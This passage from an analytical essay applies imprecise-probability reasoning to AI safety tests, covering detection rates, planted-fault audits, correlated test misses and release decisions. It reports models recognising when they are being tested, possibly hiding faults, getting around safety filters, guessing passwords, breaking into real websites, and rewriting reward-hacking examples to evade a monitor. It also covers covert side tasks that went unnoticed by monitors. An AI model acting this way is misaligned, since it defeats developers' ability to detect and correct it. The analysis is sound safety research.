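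Maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the members that gave the result the highest probability, does worse. A pass is most likely if dangerous models are common and the test never detects them, because dangerous models then always pass while safe ones sometimes fail. After a pass, the rule therefore puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.311. An alarm is most likely if dangerous models are common and the test is best at detecting them, so the rule then gives 0.885. Both figures are above the old upper probability of 0.3, so the rule incurs sure loss.

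Now suppose the developer can show that the detection rate is at least 0.5. With this single change, a pass lowers the upper end of the range and an alarm raises the lower end:

| Detection rate | Updating rule | After a pass | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | generalized Bayes | 0.001 to 0.311 | 0 to 0.885 |
| 0 to 0.9 | maximum likelihood | 0.311 | 0.885 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | generalized Bayes | 0.001 to 0.184 | 0.092 to 0.885 |
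| 0.5 to 0.9 | maximum likelihood | 0.005 | 0.885 |

The better test also removes the sure loss from maximum-likelihood updating, but the 0.005 in the last row is not credible. It comes from the most optimistic expert, who put the probability of a pass at 94.6%. The most pessimistic expert, with the same detection rate of 0.5, put it at 81.5%. That difference is a poor reason to drop her view after one test, especially since the rule would have dropped the optimist's view instead if the test had raised an alarm.

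### The detection rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate

By the formulas for the odds, a pass lowers the probability of danger when (1 − d)/(1 − f) is less than 1, which means that d is greater than f. An alarm raises the probability under the same condition, because d/f is then greater than 1. So a pass lowers the probability and an alarm raises it under every member of the credal set exactly when the lowest credible detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. Dilation requires the false-alarm rate to lie strictly between the lowest and highest credible detection rates. In the example, the false-alarm rate of 0.05 lies between detection rates of 0 and 0.9.

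Clearing the threshold is only the start, because a detection rate just above it leaves the range almost where it was:

| Lowest credible detection rate | Highest probability of danger after a pass | Lowest probability of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.1% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.8 | 8.3% | 13.9% |

The detection rate d could be lower than the false-alarm rate of 0.05 if dangerous models take more care in tests than safe ones do. This is possible because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A dangerous model with something to hide might then avoid even the innocent mistakes that set off alarms in safe models. If dangerous models instead make the same innocent mistakes as safe ones, they should set off at least as many alarms. In that case d cannot be less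 than 0.05, and a pass can never raise the probability above 0.3.

Anthropic observed elevated evaluation awareness while testing Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models. Its main precaution was to make the tests more realistic by using real computing environments and Anthropic's own code. It thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed the patterns inside the model that correspond to recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, but the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited.

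This experiment is reassuring about an ordinary model, but the detection rate concerns only dangerous ones. If Mythos Preview is safe, suppressing its awareness of tests would change its behaviour little, however well a dangerous model could hide. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that evaluation awareness could weaken such tests considerably, and by much more if the model is dangerous. This is the right comparison because dangerous models may differ from the rest, so a survey of how often models in general recognise tests would not settle the question.

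A test can also fall to the threshold because its false-alarm rate rises. Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated research tasks, and a model that failed them almost certainly lacked the skills to speed up AI research dangerously. A high score is the alarm, and nearly every model with those skills would set it off. But Opus 5 beat the best human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, although Anthropic judged from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. When models without the dangerous ability score as well as models with it would, d and f are both close to 1, and an alarm is no longer evidence that a model has the ability. Anthropic has stopped relying on these tasks for that reason.

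The developer also has to decide what counts as an alarm. In rare cases, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task. An intermediate version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic does not treat such acts as a significant risk, because the model was trying to do what the user wanted. Counting them as alarms would raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Whether this would help depends on how much more often dangerous models do such things than safe ones.

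### Testing the test on planted faults

Nobody can measure a test's detection rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows which are dangerous. In the valve case, cutting open the valves that failed would have shown how good the test was. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to deliberately train some models to misbehave, mix them with normal ones and count how many of the misbehaving ones the test catches.

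Getting past the threshold takes few planted models. If the test catches all n of them, the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate d is the solution of dⁿ = 0.05.

| Planted models, all caught | Lowest detection rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 29 | 90% |

Two planted models are therefore enough to show that a pass is evidence of safety, and five are enough for the 0.5 in the example. But if the test misses one of the five, the limit falls from 55% to 34%, and the highest probability of danger after a pass rises from 17% to 23%.

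Anthropic has carried out several exercises of this kind. In one, an automated audit without human help identified 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly. In another, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work, and cleared both harmless ones. In the most recent, the audit missed the planted model. Anthropic points out that its monitoring of models in use did detect this model's harmful behaviour, and that the miss fits its general view that an audit may not find behaviour that rarely occurs in the situations the audit covers.

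Publishing the miss was useful because it is some of the best available evidence about the detection rate. But the results cannot simply go into the table above, because the planted faults differed greatly in how well they were hidden. Anthropic says it put extensive effort into making the fault hard to find in only one of its major exercises. The detection rate may be close to 100% for easy faults but much lower for the faults that matter.

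Anthropic has tested its monitoring of training data in a similar way, on examples of *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of the known examples often enough to count them as a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught, to make them harder to spot. When the model had one attempt at each, the monitor still caught all of them often enough to meet that threshold. When it had many attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this last setting unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models against this monitor. Still, the detection rate depended heavily on how much the examples could be adapted to evade the monitor, so a single figure for d can be misleading.

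The same is true of covert tasks, where researchers tell a model to do something on the side without the monitor noticing. In one set of these tests, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give a detection rate, because a model can also fail without being noticed. The success rate was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had since moved to a stronger monitoring model. An old detection rate can therefore be too high for a new model. The planted models need to be about as capable as the model under test, and Anthropic says its confidence in one earlier study is limited because the planted models were much weaker than Mythos Preview.

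How much a pass lowers the probability of danger depends heavily on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. Suppose the test catches half of the planted models and half of the real dangers that resemble them, but none of the others. If a share q of real dangers resembles the planted ones, the overall detection rate is 0.5q. A pass lowers the probability of danger if this rate exceeds the false-alarm rate of 0.05, which requires q to be above 10%. With q at 50%, a pass lowers the upper probability only from 30% to 25%.

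The false-alarm rate needs checking too, but it is hard to find models that are known to be safe. The two harmless models in the sabotage exercise are one attempt, but two are too few to establish a rate of 5%. In another study, a brief review also found worrying behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four of the normal models used for comparison. The false-alarm rate has little effect on the upper probability after a pass. With a detection rate of at least 0.5, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% moves that probability only from 18% to 21%. After an alarm, the same change lowers the lower probability from 34% to 2.5%, so a developer has much more reason to measure the rate if it wants to know how seriously to take an alarm.

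### Ten passes and one shared cause

Developers run many tests, and it is natural to hope that ten weak ones add up to a strong one. Suppose the model passes ten tests, each with a detection rate of at least 0.5. If every miss is independent of the others, a dangerous model passes all ten with a probability of at most 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A safe model passes all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The upper probability of danger is then

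$$\frac{0.3\times0.5^{10}}{0.3\times0.5^{10}+0.7\times0.95^{10}}\approx0.0007.$$

Now suppose that one cause lies behind all the misses. Half of the dangerous models recognise every test and pass all ten, while the other half fail every one. Each test still has a detection rate of 0.5, but a dangerous model now passes all ten with a probability of 0.5, and the upper probability is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.5}{0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.95^{10}}\approx0.26.$$

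This is nearly 400 times as high as the first figure. It is also higher than the 0.184 after a single pass, so the last nine passes raised the estimate. After the first pass, the only dangerous models left are those that recognise tests, and the remaining tests detect none of them. The detection rate is then below the threshold set by the false-alarm rate, so each further pass raises the estimate slightly.

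Intermediate cases are more realistic. In the next table, some share of the dangerous models passes every test for the same reason, and the test results are independent of each other for the rest. In every row, each test alone detects half of all dangerous models.

| Share of dangerous models that escape every test | Upper probability after 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
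| none | 18% | 0.07% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.8% | 42% |
| 10% | 18% | 6.7% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 26% | 97% |

The seemingly paradoxical result in the last column arises because safe models rarely pass every test. A safe model makes an innocent mistake in one test out of twenty, so only about 6 in 1,000 get through a hundred tests without an alarm, while models that recognise tests and behave perfectly in them always get through. A spotless record is therefore suspicious, as it is for the self-driving car in Zhao and colleagues' theorem about software updates. The result depends on a safe model's mistakes being independent from test to test. If 95% of safe models passed everything and the other 5% failed everything, the bottom row would stay at 18% however many tests the developer ran.

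To find out which row is correct, the developer has to run all ten tests on the same planted models and check whether they miss the same ones. Measuring each test separately would not help, because each detects half of the dangerous models in every row. The developer can also look for evidence that does not share the tests' weakness. Anthropic relies heavily on records of its own staff using the model for real work, where there is no test to recognise. It acknowledges that this work is less varied than its tests and may never produce the strange or extreme situations in which a fault would show.

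The same question arises for the safety argument as a whole. Anthropic separates the risk that a model attempts something harmful from the risk that an attempt succeeds despite monitoring, and says the evidence for the two often comes from independent sources. If each risk were at most 5% and the two were independent, the probability of a successful attempt would be at most 0.25%. But a model that could hide its intentions well might get past both the tests and the monitoring, and then the only safe upper bound is 5%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recognises in its August report that many of its claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities, but argues that they are unlikely to have them.

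Its evidence for this comes largely from tests of covert ability, and a model that was good at hiding might also hide that ability during the tests. Anthropic couldn't rule this out for Mythos Preview, though it thought it unlikely. Mowshowitz is also sceptical that the company would notice a dangerous model in use. During cybersecurity evaluations, its models had broken into three real websites, and the company found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This suggests that the monitoring at the time had a lower detection rate than one would have hoped, though it isn't evidence that the models were hiding anything.

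### Releasing the model or holding it back

Suppose that releasing a safe model has a utility of 1, releasing a dangerous one has a utility of -4, and holding a model back has a utility of 0. A worst-case decision-maker, who follows Gamma-maximin, releases the model only if the upper probability of danger is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If releasing a dangerous model has a utility of -99 instead, the upper probability must be below 1%.

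| Evidence | Upper probability of danger | Cost of 4 | Cost of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | hold back | hold back |
| One pass, detection rate 0 to 0.9 | 31% | hold back | hold back |
| One pass, detection rate at least 0.5 | 18% | release | hold back |
| Ten passes, one common cause of misses | 26% | hold back | hold back |
| Ten passes, independent misses | 0.07% | release | release |

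After an alarm on a single test, she holds the model back whether or not she knows that the detection rate is at least 0.5. If the detection rate might be 0, she also holds it back after a pass, so the test never changes her decision and running it is a waste of money. At a cost of 4, one pass would be enough for her to release the model if she knew that the test detected at least 45% of dangerous models. At a cost of 99, the test would have to detect about 98%.

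An analyst who uses maximum-likelihood updating would also hold the model back after either result if the detection rate might be 0. But once she knows the rate is at least 0.5, she puts the probability of danger at about 0.5% after the model passes one test, and releases it even if the loss from a dangerous model would be 99. The generalized Bayes rule still allows a probability of 18%, which would give release an expected value of about −17.

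The worst-case decision-maker can again be willing to pay not to see a result. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is only 2, she releases without a test, because the upper probability of danger, 30%, is below the break-even point of 1/3. This guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 0.1. When the detection rate might be 0, running the test and releasing only after a pass guarantees only 0.065, so she would rather not have the test. If she knows that the detection rate is at least 0.5, the same plan guarantees 0.365 and she wants the test. A developer that would prefer not to run a safety test may therefore do better to spend the money first on measuring the detection rate with planted faults.

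Holding a model back may not bring the value to 0. The dangers that Anthropic considered for Mythos Preview, such as sabotage of safety research or hidden weaknesses in code, come from the model's use inside the company, which began before any outside release. Anthropic also admits that when it first used the model internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. A developer that takes the worst case seriously therefore has to decide before internal use starts. It does not yet have the records of real use that would best guard against evaluation awareness, so it has to rely more on its tests.

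The number of tests needed then depends mostly on how their misses are correlated. If releasing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 99, six passes are enough for release, provided each test detects at least half of the dangerous models and the misses are independent. But if 10% of dangerous models recognise every test and pass it, the upper probability of danger never falls below 4%, which is too high for release however many tests the model passes.
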